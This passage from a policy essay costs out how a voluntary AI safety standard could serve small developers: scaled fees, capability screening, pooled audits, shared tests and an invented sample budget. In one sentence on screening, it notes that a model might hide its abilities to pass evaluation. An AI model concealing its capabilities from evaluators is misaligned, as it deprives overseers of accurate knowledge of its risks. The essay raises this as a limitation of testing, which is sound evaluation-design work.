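The simplest remedy is to scale the fee to revenue. At 0.02 percent, the $10 million company would pay $2,000 and the $50 billion company $10 million. But if the flat fee would have been $100,000 and the smaller company's full compliance bill is $2.6 million, the change saves it less than 4 percent of that bill. Scaling the fee also makes the standards body dependent on its largest members. Townhall's column claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have nearly 90 percent of AI revenue. If that is right, they would supply most of the budget, and the body would need the same protection from its funders as its auditors do.

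Basing duties on a model's capabilities saves much more, because developers whose models can't do anything very dangerous avoid most of the testing. Suppose that 100 small members each make one model, that two of the models are dangerous, and that full testing costs $600,000 per model, or $60 million in total. Suppose also that a $40,000 screening test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. Screening all 100 models and fully testing the roughly 12 that are flagged would cost about $11 million. On average, the screening would miss one dangerous model for every five such groups of members. It would more often miss a model that hides its abilities, and a model that passes today may become dangerous when somebody gives it better tools. Members should therefore repeat the screening after major changes, and the standards body should fully test a few randomly chosen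 models that passed.

Revenue thresholds are easier to apply, since accountants already calculate revenue. Under the $500 million threshold in Illinois, a developer with revenue of $499 million needs no audit, however dangerous its models are. The Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, by Ziosi and co-authors, treats which companies such policies should cover as an open design choice. A voluntary standard could use revenue to decide how much help a member gets, but not which tests it must run. If the standard excuses new companies from some duties, the exemption should expire, as it does for emerging growth companies, though their five-year limit would be far too long in AI.

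Members that share a test suite split the cost of the experts who write it. If 30 members need a test that costs $300,000 to write, sharing one costs each member $10,000. Each still pays for the computing to run it, and any mistake in the test affects all 30.

Large developers may also get some of their testing by testing each other's models. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating an agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. A company with ten employees has no testing team to offer in return, so a standards body should give its small members access to testers.

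A pooled audit fund could use large members' fees to pay for small members' audits. This would cover one of a small member's larger bills and keep it from choosing the cheapest auditor. But audits would still take up staff time. With so few qualified auditors, small members could wait months for an audit, and the standards body would have to decide whether they may release their models in the meantime.

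Finally, a standard can offer small members a simpler way to comply. The EU's Code of Practice does this and also lets small companies ask the AI Office for support. A template for the safety framework, one yearly report instead of several, and a help desk would save staff time without making any test easier. Simplification does harm when it removes the records an outsider needs to check the results, so a ten-person company can do without a board committee but still has to log every run.

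Entry conditions, like costs, can keep small developers out. Fladgate describes a British scheme for buying AI research that drops the usual turnover and track-record requirements to avoid excluding small firms. A standards body could admit any developer that accepts the duties of membership, instead of requiring proof of frontier capability as the Frontier Model Forum does.

### A sample budget

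The budget below combines these remedies. Every figure is invented. The small member has revenue of $10 million and makes one model a year, and the large one has revenue of $50 billion and makes ten. "With help" means a fee of 0.02 percent of revenue, pooled audits, shared tests and simpler paperwork. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Item | Small, no help | Small, with help | Small, with help, model passes the screening | Large, no help |
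|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | 100 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Compliance staff | 900 | 450 | 200 | 900 |
| Company-wide audit | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Security upgrades | 600 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Evaluation computing | 200 | 200 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Expert labour | 250 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Audit of models | 150 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Total | 2,600 | 1,302 | 242 | 8,000 |
| Share of revenue | 26% | 13% | 2.4% | 0.016% |

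The budget leaves out delayed releases, which would add $400,000 for the small company and $800 million for the large one in the earlier example. It also understates the large company's costs by assuming that its fixed costs are the same as the small one's. Even if its fixed costs were ten times as high, its budgeted total would be only 0.05 percent of revenue.

Subsidies and simpler paperwork halve the small member's bill to 13 percent of revenue, which is still more than many companies could pay. The remaining cost is mostly security and staff, which the standards body can't easily share among members. The screening cuts the bill much further, to 2.4 percent. Joining would then be worthwhile if the mark were worth at least $242,000 a year to the company, which is less than half of what it might save on customers' questionnaires.

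The large member can easily afford to help pay for small members' audits. Its fee under the revenue scale would be $10 million a year, which would raise its total cost to $17.9 million, or 0.036 percent of revenue. Three members of that size would contribute $30 million a year to the pool, enough to audit about 54 small members that need full testing.

### A small developer with a dangerous model

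The hardest case is a small company whose model is dangerous. For example, a company with 12 people and revenue of $3 million might adapt a large open-weight model for biology, and the new version could help an amateur make a pathogen. A revenue threshold would exempt the company. A scaled fee would cost it $600 but wouldn't pay for any tests. A capability trigger would correctly impose the full duties, and the pool would pay the auditor, but the company would still need $600,000 for security, a fifth of its revenue.

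The standards body could arrange for small developers that can't secure a model themselves to keep it on secure servers shared by several members, which might cost a fraction of building their own. Developers that still can't protect the model shouldn't have the mark or release it. This barrier to entry is justified for the same reason that a small laboratory isn't allowed to handle dangerous viruses if it can't afford proper containment.

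But the company can decline to join, or leave if the screening goes badly. Cheap membership removes one excuse for staying out, and customers may ask why the company doesn't have the mark, though it may have no customers if it plans to give the model away. A voluntary standard can't stop the company from releasing the model. Only a law that applies based on the model's capabilities, regardless of the developer's size, could do that.
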